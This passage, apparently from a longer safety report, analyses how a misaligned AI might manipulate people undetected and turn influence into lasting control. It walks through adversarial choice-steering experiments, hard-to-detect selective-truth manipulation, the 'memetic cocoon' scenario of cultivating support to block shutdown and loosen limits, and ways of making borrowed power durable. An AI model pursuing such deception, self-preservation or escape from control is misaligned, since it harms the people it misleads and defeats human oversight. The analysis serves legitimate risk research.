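Defenders have begun to list these weaknesses themselves. Schneier (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Security*, presents an attempt to map weaknesses in human thinking the way security testers map weaknesses in software. But the work is at an early stage. *Position: AI Development Should Prioritize Cognitive Security* (2026) calls research on how AI affects people's thinking "ad hoc and fragmented" and says the field lacks a framework.

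### Training an algorithm to steer choices

An attacker can avoid most of the risk of experimenting on people by practising on a model of them. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) tested this with three simple tasks. In one, people repeatedly chose between two squares on a screen and earned a cent whenever a smiley face appeared. Before each choice, an algorithm decided which squares would pay. It was designed to make people prefer one particular square, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole task.

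The researchers trained a small neural network to imitate the choices of 484 people who had done a similar task. They then trained the algorithm against this network for hundreds of thousands of steps, rewarding the algorithm whenever the network picked the target square. Finally, the algorithm played against 157 new people, who chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% that equal rewards might suggest.

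Nobody had given the algorithm any tactics. It learned to put rewards on the target when a person was likely to choose it, and to use up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to see them. Some simulated players tended to return to the target right after trying the other square and getting no reward. The algorithm learned to place a reward on the other square at that moment, so they missed it.

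This result depends on hiding information, because people saw only the rewards from their own choices. It is reasonable to prefer the square that seems to give more rewards. The algorithm controlled the evidence, much like the prosecutor who designs a test in *Bayesian Persuasion*, so its success does not prove that it found a flaw in how people reason.

In another task, which tested attention, people had to press a key for a common signal and hold back for a rare one. The algorithm could control only the timing of the rare signals, and it could not see how anyone responded. It spread them out but put more of them near the end, when people were more prone to mistakes. This raised the average number of errors in 350 trials from 9.5 to 11.7.

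In the third task, people could invest money with the algorithm over ten rounds. The experimenters tripled whatever a person invested, and the algorithm chose how much to give back. When its aim was to earn as much as possible, it repaid generously at first, cut repayments sharply once people trusted it, and repaid nothing in the last round. Con artists have used the same tactic for centuries, so in this case the search found a weakness that defenders already knew about.

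The tactics depended heavily on who or what was being manipulated. The algorithm trained on human choices got a simple learning program to pick the target square only 55% of the time. An algorithm trained on that program got the model imitating people to pick the target 58% of the time, far below the 76% for the algorithm trained on human choices. A defender with the wrong model of how people choose could therefore test that model thoroughly and still miss the weaknesses real people have.

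### A contest between models and intuition

The two-squares task came from a contest announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) to test whether mathematical models steer people better than psychological intuition does. Dan and Loewenstein point out that 100 trials with 25 rewards for each option allow about 6 × 10⁴⁶ possible reward schedules. That is too many to try on people, but a model of how people choose can direct the search towards promising ones.

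*Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025) reports that the model-based approach was the most successful. According to Neuroscience News' *Modeling Human Behavior with Math*, the best schedule used CATIE, a model that combines several habits, such as following trends and repeating earlier choices. That schedule outperformed those based on intuition and on a standard learning algorithm.

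However, *Behind RaCaS*, an account by one of the competitors, reports that the highest-scoring scheme began with a human hunch. The scheme's designers tested early versions on colleagues, who kept saying they had worked out the logic. The designers guessed that people enjoy predicting what comes next, so they gave the target option a regular pattern of rewards and disrupted the pattern whenever someone chose the other option. People chose the target 69.8% of the time. Both accounts can be true if CATIE won the part of the contest in which competitors had to fix the rewards in advance, because the hunch-based scheme adjusted rewards in response to people's choices.

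A clever idea tested on colleagues thus worked about as well as Dezfouli and colleagues' trained algorithm, although the two experiments used different participants. Human defenders can evidently find such weaknesses too. Existing knowledge was also incomplete, since psychologists had studied rewards for decades and the competitors still had to discover how well a lengthening pattern would work.

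These experiments all involved tiny stakes and allowed only a few moves. An AI that writes messages has far more options but would also need a much better model of people. Dezfouli and colleagues warn that a model trained on ordinary behaviour becomes unreliable when an attacker pushes people into unusual situations. If some very strange inputs would work on people, such a model would probably predict their effects least accurately, so an AI would have to test them on real people to find out which ones work.

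### The dispute over cognitive exploits

The most extreme version of the argument from search involves "cognitive exploits", which Linch describes as inputs that hijack human thinking the way a software exploit hijacks a program. A software exploit can make a program treat an attacker's data as instructions. A cognitive exploit might be a phrase, image or sound that would make someone comply without being convinced.

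In a 2023 podcast, the economist Bryan Caplan dismissed the idea that any intelligence could find ten words that would make him kill himself. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows about 10⁴³ sequences of ten words, so nobody can check them all. But their number isn't evidence that any of them is dangerous, and almost all are gibberish. People who take the idea more seriously tend to worry more about sounds and images than about ordinary sentences.

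Researchers can make tiny changes to a picture that cause an AI to misidentify it completely. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023) found that such changes also affect what people see, but far less than they affect machines. This is some evidence that weaknesses found in a machine can carry over to people. However, the effect on people was only a slight bias in how they classified pictures, which is much weaker than control over what they do.

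Flashing lights come closer to hijacking the brain. In December 1997, a scene with flashing lights in an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* sent hundreds of Japanese children to hospital, many of them with seizures. But the lights disrupted the children's brains without controlling what they did, and a misaligned AI would usually need someone to do something specific and fairly complicated, such as approving a contract.

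Attacking a mind is also harder than attacking a program. An attacker can copy a program, inspect its code and run it a million times, and an exploit that works on one copy works on all. People differ from one another, change from day to day and remember failed attempts. Vincent Ginis, a professor at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, points out that software has an intended function, so it is clear when an attacker has made it do something else. Human thinking has no such intended function, which makes it hard to say where legitimate persuasion ends and exploitation begins.

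Linch thinks superhuman persuasion does not require cognitive exploits, and premise 5 does not require them either. An AI could combine ordinary weaknesses, such as trust in an adviser who has usually been right, in ways that nobody anticipated.

### Why influence leaves little trace

Attacks on people's thinking often go undetected, even in hindsight, whereas cyberattacks eventually become visible. Ginis argues that when people's beliefs shift, they tend to come up with a justification afterwards, if they notice the change at all.

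Manipulation can be hard to detect partly because every message may be true. An assistant that wants a company to buy more servers could report each shortage and leave out the weeks when demand was low, and a fact-checker would find no errors. Sabour and colleagues tested an assistant with a hidden goal and a list of manipulation tactics, and classed only 3.9% of its responses in financial scenarios and 1.9% in emotional ones as fabricating information. The assistant relied much more on flattering people, evoking pleasant feelings and changing the subject.

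*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that trusting the AI will usually be in a person's interest, so the AI is unlike a salesman, whom people know to resist. The difficulty is noticing the rare piece of advice that is wrong and being willing to look into it.

Manipulation is also hard to detect because nobody knows what the person would have believed without it. Suppose a manager approves more servers after a month of talking to an AI. She might have approved them anyway, and she can't rerun the month without the AI to find out. Asking her whether the AI influenced her doesn't settle the question, because she would answer using the beliefs it may have changed.

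Tools that check for a weakness can have the same weakness, just as advisers who use the same model share its errors. A second monitoring AI adds nothing if it has the same blind spots as the first. Counting obvious tactics such as guilt or false urgency is also unreliable, because how often a model uses them does not predict how well it manipulates people.

Explanations that accompany AI advice are supposed to help users judge when to trust an AI. Researchers have also used a model of human behaviour to alter these explanations so that they pushed people towards decisions the researchers had chosen. People often noticed nothing odd about the altered explanations.

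### How many people it takes to detect a small shift

Researchers can still detect influence by comparing a group that uses an AI with a group that doesn't. Suppose the public is evenly split on a yes-or-no question and an AI moves support from 50% to 51%. By the usual standards, a study should have at most a 5% chance of reporting an effect that does not exist (the significance level) and an 80% chance of finding one that does (the power). The number of people needed in each group is then approximately:

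*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the levels of support in the two groups, and 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and power. For a shift from 50% to 51%, the part in square brackets is 0.4999 and the squared difference is 0.0001, so *n* is about 39,000 people per group, or about 78,000 in total.

| Shift from 50% support | People needed in each group |
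|---|---|
| 1 point | 39,000 |
| 2 points | 9,800 |
| 5 points | 1,600 |
| 10 points | 390 |
| 20 points | 90 |

Halving the size of an effect roughly quadruples the number of people needed to detect it. Velez and colleagues, who estimated that their covert chatbot would move a vote by 1 point, had 3,160 participants. Even if they had split everyone into two equal groups and asked a simple yes-or-no question, they could have reliably detected only shifts of about 5 points or more. Asking people's opinions beforehand reduces the number of participants needed. If earlier answers account for 64% of the variation in later ones, about 14,000 people per group are enough to detect a one-point shift.

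Researchers also have to know which opinion to measure, so influence they failed to predict is harder to detect. If they tested 100 opinions at the 5% significance level and the AI had influenced none of them, they would expect about five false alarms. A standard correction for this raises the number of people needed to about 93,000 per group.

It may also be hard to find a comparison group that AI hasn't influenced. In *Cognitive security as an AI safety cause area* (2026), the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt calls for large studies of how AI affects people over time. One reader commented that it may soon be hard to find anyone willing to avoid AI. Steinhardt replied by citing a study that paid randomly chosen people to stop using Facebook, and the same approach could work for chatbots. But people who give up chatbots still read articles and talk to colleagues that AI has influenced. If the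 AI moved users by 1 point and everyone else by half a point, the measured difference would be only half a point, and the study would need about 157,000 people per group to detect it.

Sample size limits the AI too. To learn that one argument wins one percentage point more support than another, it would have to try each on tens of thousands of people. A popular chatbot has enough conversations to do this, but an agent working inside one company does not.

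Large effects are much harder to hide, as the table shows. If an AI moved its users by 20 points, a small study could detect it, and ordinary polls might show an unexplained change. If each user had a 13.2% chance of mentioning an ulterior motive, as in Sabour and colleagues' financial scenarios, there would be a 94% chance that at least one of 20 users would do so. But someone would still have to take that remark seriously, and some suspicions are mistaken. In the emotional scenarios, 2.5% of people suspected the honest assistant. At that rate, there would be 25,000 mistaken suspicions among a million users.

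An AI could avoid these limits by having a large effect on very few people. If it won over 100 officials among a million users, average opinion would move by no more than 0.01 points, too little for any survey to detect. But those officials would have to do something, such as sign a contract or change a password, and that would leave records an auditor could examine. Small shifts in opinion among many people leave no such records and can still decide a close vote. If those shifts kept accumulating in one direction, though, polls would eventually show the change, even if nobody could say what had caused it.

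### Could anything count against the argument?

Sceptics make the serious objection that an appeal to unknown weaknesses is compatible with every possible observation, so we learn nothing from it. If an AI fails to manipulate people in experiments, a believer can reply that it hasn't found the right weakness yet, and if nobody sees manipulation in the world, the believer can say that it is well hidden. The same reasoning could support any fear. For example, it could equally support the claim that AI is secretly steering people to build more AI or the claim that it is steering them to ban it.

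Some arguments about AI risk can be accused of treating a danger as real because no one has disproved it. Bengio and colleagues observe that researchers have described ways of losing control of AI "without arguments proving their impossibility", but hardly anyone can prove that a vaguely described danger is impossible. They invoke the precautionary principle because the harm would be extreme and its likelihood is unknown. They also cite experiments in which AI systems deceived people, so their case does not rest on ignorance alone. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* notes that the book's thesis depends on questions the two "perhaps cannot" conclusively settle, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

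The objection succeeds against the bare claim that unknown weaknesses might exist, but a more specific claim can be tested. If search reveals dangerous weaknesses, then well-funded red teams (groups that attack a system to find its faults) should find some when they train AI systems to steer consenting volunteers. With more effort, they should be able to steer people more strongly, and tactics that work on one group should work on others. If several such teams failed, or if their results stopped improving as they used more capable models, the argument would be weaker.

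Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a dangerous weakness exists, and that any one red team has a 30% chance of finding it if it does. After five independent teams have failed to find it, the estimate should fall to about 14%. If all five used the same methods and had the same blind spots, their failures would count as only one, and the estimate should fall only to about 41%.

This evidence would never be complete, because volunteers are unlikely to agree to a study that might give them delusions, and a team that fails with today's models learns less about later ones. A commenter on Steinhardt's post points out that a good simulation of how people respond to AI could also help someone manipulate them. Steinhardt replies that an unscrupulous company could already experiment on its own users, so simulations help outside evaluators more than they help such a company. So far, the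 lack of alarming results is only modest evidence of safety, because few teams have searched hard.

People have repeatedly discovered weaknesses only after something had exploited them. Steinhardt cites many reports of people who developed delusions after long conversations with chatbots, including some with no history of mental illness. We can't tell from these reports how often the chatbot was the cause, but they drew attention to a danger that emerged through use. OpenAI likewise released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o to the public and then withdrew it.

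Another of Steinhardt's examples is weaker evidence that such dangers are unpredictable. Scammers used live fake video to impersonate the finance chief and other staff of the engineering firm Arup, and persuaded an employee to send them $25.6 million in 15 transfers. People had warned about fake video for years, so the danger was known, but the company's procedures failed to stop it.

People noticed all of these cases, some within days, which is evidence against the claim that manipulation would stay hidden. But the harm in each was conspicuous, and none involved an AI that was trying to avoid attention. Cases that nobody noticed also can't appear in a record of known ones, so the record is little help in estimating how many there have been.

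## Could influence turn into lasting control?

When a company finds out that an AI agent has tricked a manager into buying servers, it can cancel the order and shut the agent down. Premise 6 is that influence can build up into control that people can't undo so easily. No AI system has yet gained control of this kind, so the argument rests on scenarios, theories about why institutions serve people, and historical cases of outsiders who gained power through others.

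### Power over people and power to do things

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes two kinds of power. Power over someone is the ability to get them to do things they wouldn't otherwise do. Power to do things is a general capacity to act, which can come from money, land or technology. When an AI gains power over someone, that person becomes subject to it, but power to do things can grow without anyone losing out. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may become rich and powerful while patients live longer.

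The usual argument for expecting AI systems to seek power is that power helps with almost any goal. This argument concerns power to do things, so it doesn't directly follow that an AI's gain is humanity's loss.

Influence gives an AI power over people, which it can use to gain the power to do things. An agent that persuades an engineer to give it more servers has power over the engineer only while the engineer listens to it, but it may keep the servers for years. This does little harm to others if the servers would have stood idle, but a lot of harm if the agent takes them from a hospital or uses them to monitor the people who could switch it off.

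Power over people isn't always harmful either. Bales borrows the example of a basketball coach who tells players how to train and where to play, with their consent and for their benefit. He describes three ways in which people could lose out:

- domination, in which an AI has illegitimate power over people
- incapacitation, in which people can no longer build good lives, for example because they can't get food or shelter
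- disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses its say in how civilisation develops

Influence leads most directly to domination. An AI that steered a few hundred officials might leave everyone else's daily life comfortable. Disenfranchisement is closer to premise 6, but a borderline case arises if an AI changes what people want and they then vote for what they now want. Bales doesn't count this as disenfranchisement, though he thinks it raises similar issues. If the AI could keep adjusting people's wishes indefinitely, they would lose the ability to shape their society even though they still held elections.

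An AI would have little reason to seek lasting control over civilisation unless its goals were broad. In Bales's example, a system that only has to advise on one stock trade within the next minute has no use for such control.

The AI's abilities also have to fall within what Bales calls a "Goldilocks zone". A weak system can't gain power over people, and a sufficiently strong one may not need it, because it would gain nothing from their labour and have nothing to fear from them. AI may never reach this zone, or may pass through it and then leave people alone. But a system that no longer needed people could still take the resources they live on. Bales considers the case for radical disempowerment speculative and the question unsettled.

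### The memetic cocoon

*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* observes that classic arguments about AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that AI systems could take over very easily and in many ways. *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, a blog post from late 2025, does not make that assumption. "Memetic" refers to ideas that spread from person to person, and the cocoon is the public support that protects an AI while it is still vulnerable.

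1. An AI runs in one large data centre and can't move elsewhere without losing much of its ability. People would notice if it tried to build anything like a drone factory, and they would shut it down.
2. Winning over only the staff who could switch it off is also risky. If it persuaded some but not others, the company would split, and legislators or foreign governments could still intervene.
3. The AI therefore tries to make its shutdown unpopular with as many people as possible, starting with those who take up new beliefs most readily.
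4. Because the public can dismiss a group of fanatics, the AI gives its message several layers. Devotees find something like a religion in it, a wider audience finds a promise of partnership and economic renewal, and the most sophisticated find a hint that the AI will win anyway, so they may as well help.
5. As support grows, institutions gain by going along with it. The AI's developer profits from engaged users, and politicians become reluctant to offend a large movement.
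6. Public values shift, and the limits on the AI shift with them.
7. Once the AI no longer needs anyone's consent, it pursues its original goals more directly.

In the sixth and most distinctive step, a revised version of the post argues that the limits people place on AI depend on their values and interests, so an AI that changes these can loosen its limits without breaking any. Suppose a developer forbids its AI to ask users for favours because most people would find that creepy. If users come to see the AI as a friend, the rule starts to seem unkind, and the developer may drop it. This is an institutional weakness because the limits loosen even though the procedure for setting them works as intended.

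The scenario requires AI to remain at an intermediate level for a long time, able to influence people on a large scale but unable to seize infrastructure safely. The AI must also be allowed to talk to the public and be able to plan far ahead. One AI must also be dominant, or nearly so, because if many developers had systems capable of a faster takeover, at least one of those systems would probably attempt it first.

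The author scored how favourable the world was to the scenario, with 10 as the most favourable. Shutting AI down was already close to unthinkable, so that condition got an 8. AI systems' long-term planning and influence each got a 3, which is probably too low for the systems of late 2026. The existence of a single dominant AI got a 2, and so did the protection of a particular AI by a social movement.

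The scenario's weakest point is its need for one dominant AI. Its author expects one AI to dominate if the most capable systems can run only in the largest data centres, but several competing companies own such data centres. In the revised version, the author also estimates that 25 to 30% of the public will readily switch to fanatical beliefs, but gives no data. The nearest real example, the campaign to keep GPT-4o, delayed the model's retirement by only about six months.

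A mass movement also has to be visible to work. The author replies that people are alert to open threats but much less alert to slow changes in ideas, so an AI could always find a low-risk next step. Each step may carry little risk, but small risks add up over a long campaign. The AI would be best protected if observers could see the movement but not who had started it.

### Losing control without a scheming AI

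*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control permanently even if no AI ever planned it. On this view, institutions serve people partly because people deliberately control them, such as by voting, striking or boycotting a company. A reason that is easier to overlook is that institutions need people. Wages account for about 60% of US economic output, and consumer spending for about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

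AI could remove this dependence on people one job at a time. A company replaces its staff with AI because its rivals are doing so. As wages shrink, people have less to spend, and businesses have less reason to make what they want. The government gets more of its revenue from AI companies and less from workers, so it has less reason to respond to citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that rely on oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens.

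"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that attempts to fix one institution are likely to put more strain on another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for example, people could still buy what they need, but they would depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Citizens might even be richer than before while having less and less say, which would make the loss of control hard to notice. In the extreme case, AI systems would outbid people for land and energy, and many people could no longer afford necessities.

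The argument probably overstates how much people's rights depend on their usefulness. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Retired people do little paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote and because workers expect to retire. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that these protections exist in societies that still need most of their people, and that we have no example of one that doesn't.

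*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes how institutions could break down, rather than drift away from people. It contrasts "decisive" risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent AI, with "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. In an illustrative scenario set in 2035, years of AI-generated propaganda, mass surveillance, insecure household devices and unstable markets have worn down trust. A cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments that no longer trust one another fail to coordinate and drift into war.

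Kasirzadeh considers the objection that humanity has survived and recovered from the collapse of past civilisations, and replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted the global economy. But this shows only that a shock can spread quickly. Most economies recovered within a few years, so the pandemic is poor evidence that a collapse would be irreversible.

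| | Memetic cocoon | Gradual disempowerment | Accumulated disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requires an AI with its own plan | Yes | No | No |
| What drives it | Public support that the AI cultivates | Competition to replace people | Many harms that reinforce one another |
| What people might notice first | A popular movement | Growing prosperity | Repeated crises |
| What happens to institutions | They protect the AI | They work, but no longer for people | They collapse |

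### How a misaligned AI could exploit the drift

A misaligned AI could benefit from these trends without starting them. Suppose an agent advises a tax office that would probably automate its appeals department within five years anyway. The agent recommends automating it now, which does save money. It then recommends closing the training scheme for human appeals officers, since they are no longer needed. Each recommendation is sensible on its own, but together they speed up a change that was already under way and make it harder to reverse.

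Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems may be better than people at turning influence in one area into influence in another, for example by using a company's profits to shape regulation. The societal collapse that Kasirzadeh describes would be less useful to an AI that needs electricity and chip factories. But the distrust that comes before it could help the AI, because officials who no longer believe newspapers or colleagues may rely more on their AI assistants.

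In an invented example, people start out making all of a government's decisions, and competition alone reduces their share by 5% a year. After 20 years, they make 36% of the decisions. If a misaligned AI quietly raises the rate to 6% a year, people make only 29% after 20 years, and their share falls below half after about eleven years instead of nearly fourteen. Nobody could have forecast the original rate precisely enough to recognise that the extra percentage point came from manipulation.

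The two explanations lead to different predictions only when handing work to AI is a bad idea. Ordinary competition gives an office no reason to automate a task that people do better and more cheaply, so an agent that kept recommending it would look suspicious. A careful agent would avoid doing so. An agent that did recommend it might still have no plan of its own, because its developer could have trained it to promote AI products to increase sales.

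### Why borrowed power is fragile

An AI that acts through people has only the power they give it, and they can take it back. Thomas Cromwell ran much of England's government for Henry VIII during the 1530s, but in 1540 the king turned against him and had him executed within two months of his arrest. An AI adviser could lose its position just as quickly if a new minister preferred a different product.

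Suppose an AI's control depends on ten officials, each with a 10% chance per year of leaving, losing office or changing their mind. If it needs all ten, it has a 35% chance of keeping them for one year and about a 0.5% chance of keeping them for five. If it needs any five, it has about an 82% chance of still having at least five after five years. Control through people can therefore last for some time if the AI has more supporters than it needs, and longer if it can replace the ones it loses. But the more people it recruits, the more people there are who could report it.

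An AI's influence lasts longer when the AI uses it to gain things it doesn't have to keep asking for, such as its own income or copies of itself on computers that nobody monitors. The British East India Company did something similar in Bengal. In 1757 it conspired with Mir Jafar, a commander in the ruler's army, who held back his troops at the Battle of Plassey. The Company then made him ruler, but its position was insecure as long as it relied on friendly rulers. In 1765, after further fighting, it obtained the right to collect Bengal's taxes, so it could pay its own army whether or not the local ruler approved.

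### What the conquistadors show

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), Kokotajlo argues from historical conquests that a small force can gain control of a much larger society with only modest advantages. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. At the final assault on the Aztec capital two years later, he had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI takeover might likewise be a conflict between two human groups, one of which has AI advisers. In this scenario, the group with AI advisers wins, and the advisers gradually become the real rulers.

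The Spaniards' allies had their own reasons for fighting. The city-state of Tlaxcala had resisted the Aztecs for decades, the archaeologist David Carballo writes in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021). Its people fought the Spaniards at first, then supplied them with warriors, food, shelter and local knowledge. In their experience, a victorious city taxed the places it defeated but left their politics and religion alone, so they expected a very different outcome from the one they got. They still negotiated some self-government, which lasted for the rest of the sixteenth century.

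People who help an AI would have aims of their own, but those aims might not prevent it from taking control. Tlaxcala had its own aims when it allied with the Spanish, and it still came under Spanish rule. Its people made a reasonable bargain based on how earlier conquerors had behaved, but the Spanish behaved differently. Officials who assume that an AI's ambitions resemble those of a human lobbyist could make the same mistake.

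People's eventual resistance didn't undo the conquests either. In Peru, Francisco Pizarro's men ruled partly through Manco Inca, an emperor they controlled. He escaped and led a rebellion that destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he couldn't retake his capital. Exposing a manipulator can unite its opponents, as defenders of human control hope, but it has to happen while those opponents are still strong enough to win.

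Critics of Kokotajlo's argument replied that disease, particularly smallpox, accounted for much of the conquerors' success. Kokotajlo first conceded that such takeovers might need a period of chaos, then withdrew the concession after reading three histories. One of his reasons is that Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander, seized major ports around the Indian Ocean without the help of an epidemic. However, Afonso wanted ports, and taking a port is much easier than ruling an empire.

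Kokotajlo acknowledges that he isn't a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI. The cases he chose are also all successes. By contrast, Spain did not defeat the last independent Maya kingdom until 1697, partly because the Maya had no single ruler whom an invader could capture. The cases show that outsiders can turn a society's divisions into lasting control, but like the coups described earlier, they involved soldiers.

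### Rival AI systems and rival states

Whether one AI could keep what it gained depends heavily on other AIs. Bales points out that if several AIs compete and none is dominant, people could ally with some of them against the rest. A rival might detect fake supporters that humans had missed, and the rival's developer would have a commercial reason to publicise them. The memetic cocoon assumes that no such rival exists. The comparison with Cortés assumes that there are competing AIs, which *Cortés AI risk and the dynamics of competing conquerors* lists among the assumptions that may turn out to be false.

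Rivalry among the Spanish conquerors did little to help the people they conquered. Cortés defeated a Spanish force sent to arrest him, then added the survivors to his own army. Pizarro's side fought a civil war while conquering Peru. Kokotajlo expects that AI systems could likewise take control while competing fiercely with one another.

Bales argues that whether AI systems would cooperate against people depends partly on whether people have anything to offer them, and on whether the systems can make more reliable agreements with each other than with humans. For now people have a lot to offer, so an AI that helped expose a rival AI could expect something in return. That incentive would weaken as AI systems came to need people less. Systems with different goals might also still agree on wanting fewer restrictions.

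Rivalry between states could also make an AI's influence harder to sustain. An AI that steered one government would not control the others, and a hostile state's intelligence service would be glad to reveal that its enemy's ministers were following a machine's instructions. But the same rivalry pushes every state to adopt AI. Kulveit and colleagues warn that countries that keep people in charge may fall behind, so the strongest economies would be those where people have lost the most power. A government that learned that AI advisers had misled its neighbour might therefore publicise this but keep using its own AI advisers.

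## Which defences are available, and do they work?

AI companies and the EU have adopted rules on manipulation by AI, but they wrote them mostly with human culprits in mind. Labelling a written argument as AI-generated does little to make it less persuasive. Older precautions, such as calling a colleague back to confirm a request before sending money, look more promising against a misaligned AI, but hardly anyone has tested them for that purpose.

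### Company thresholds

In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks covered by its Frontier Safety Framework. The framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody took precautions. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) says the new level for manipulation covers models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts.

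The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* keeps this level but calls it exploratory. It lists manipulation, alongside weapons and cyberattacks, under misuse, which it defines as harm by "threat actors" who use a model's capabilities. For misuse risks, Google has to show that its safeguards are adequate before it releases a model to outsiders, but not before its own staff use it. A highly manipulative model used only by staff would need better protection against theft, but crossing this level would not by itself restrict what the model did inside the company.

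Google handles misaligned models separately. It reviews the risk periodically once a model understands its situation and evades basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out a serious loss of human control. These reviews cover high-risk use inside Google. An AI that deceived its overseers could reach this level, but the definition doesn't mention influence over people. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) keeps this separation.

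The manipulation tests are still useful for both problems, because a model's ability to change minds doesn't depend on who chose its goal. However, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* explains that the framework looks for harmful outcomes, such as economic loss or damage to democracy. An AI that won over officials one at a time might cause no such visible harm until late in its plan.

The framework also depends on defences outside the company. Google does not recommend costlier security for manipulative models, partly because it expects manipulation to do harm slowly and partly because of "the viability of social defenses". It may accept a release more readily if rival models are just as capable and have weaker safeguards. That makes sense for a single release, which would add little to the existing danger, but if every company reasoned this way, they could all lower their safeguards to match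 the least careful one.

Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* points out the contrast with OpenAI, which had tracked persuasion since 2023 in its own rules, the Preparedness Framework, but removed it in April 2025. The company said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of misuse. The revised framework tracked only risks that were plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Gradual changes in opinion are hard to measure and are not instantaneous. Premise 6 raises the question of whether they could become impossible to remedy.

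Manipulation reappeared in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. The document sets three risk tiers each for hacking, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI writes that monitoring after release may be a better response than testing beforehand. Monitoring can catch customers who run propaganda campaigns, but it comes too late if a model has already influenced the staff who decide whether to release it.

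The document defines loss of control to include autonomous conduct that would be extortion if a person did it, so the definition covers blackmail by an AI. If an AI flattered a manager or chose which facts she saw, that would be harder to classify as loss of control or manipulation, because the document's examples of manipulation concern influence operations, elections and other public campaigns.

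In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (August 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework. Hacking, not persuasion, prompted the revision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes safeguards against misalignment and misuse during research, internal use and public release. Isolating a model during research weakens premise 4 by limiting whom the model can contact, but it can still communicate with the researchers who work with it.

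A manipulation threshold doesn't ensure that a company's models refuse to manipulate people. In August 2025, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always complied when testers asked them to persuade someone of a controversial or conspiratorial claim. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* found that GPT and Claude models had since improved, while Gemini had got worse, even though Google is the company with such a threshold. The test measures whether models obey a user's request, so it is better evidence about misuse than about premise 1.

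### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025. A company can face a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 5 of the Act applies when all of the following are true:

1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system in the EU.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
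3. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. As a result, they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
5. This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

A second ban covers systems that exploit people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability, or a specific social or economic situation. Loneliness is not on that list, but the first ban could apply to an AI that deceived lonely people.

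The ban may apply to a misaligned AI that manipulates people without any human intending it. The word "purposefully" seems to require intent, but the third test refers to the effect as well as the aim, and the Act's preamble states that nobody needs to have intended the harm. In non-binding guidelines, the European Commission interprets the ban as covering systems that learn manipulative techniques in training. Under that interpretation, the ban could cover a chatbot like those Williams and Carroll studied, which learned to deceive vulnerable users because training rewarded good ratings.

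Proof would be harder, because a regulator would have to show what a person would have decided without the AI, which is often impossible to know. The harm test also poorly fits a plan with many small steps. If the agent from the first section lied to get more servers, the company might lose a few thousand dollars, which could be hard to call significant harm. If the agent instead proposed a load test with a documented error rate, as in the example based on *Bayesian Persuasion*, it might not have deceived anyone.

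The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and most research and testing before a product reaches the market. In these settings, an AI could interact with some of the most powerful officials and with the engineers who control its training.

Separate rules have applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice describes how to comply. It lists harmful manipulation and loss of control among the four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess. Its description of harmful manipulation includes targeting "high-stakes decision-makers", which is closer to a misaligned AI's likely strategy than the public campaigns OpenAI emphasises.

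The law gives developers a financial reason to train manipulative habits out of their models (premise 1) and to look for manipulation before an outsider finds it (premise 5), though it can't deter an AI directly. It also creates extra testing work and some uncertainty about where lawful persuasion ends.

### Labels on text and images

The AI Act also requires labelling. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* notes that two similar bills in the US Congress did not pass. Labels are meant to make people more careful, which would weaken premise 5.

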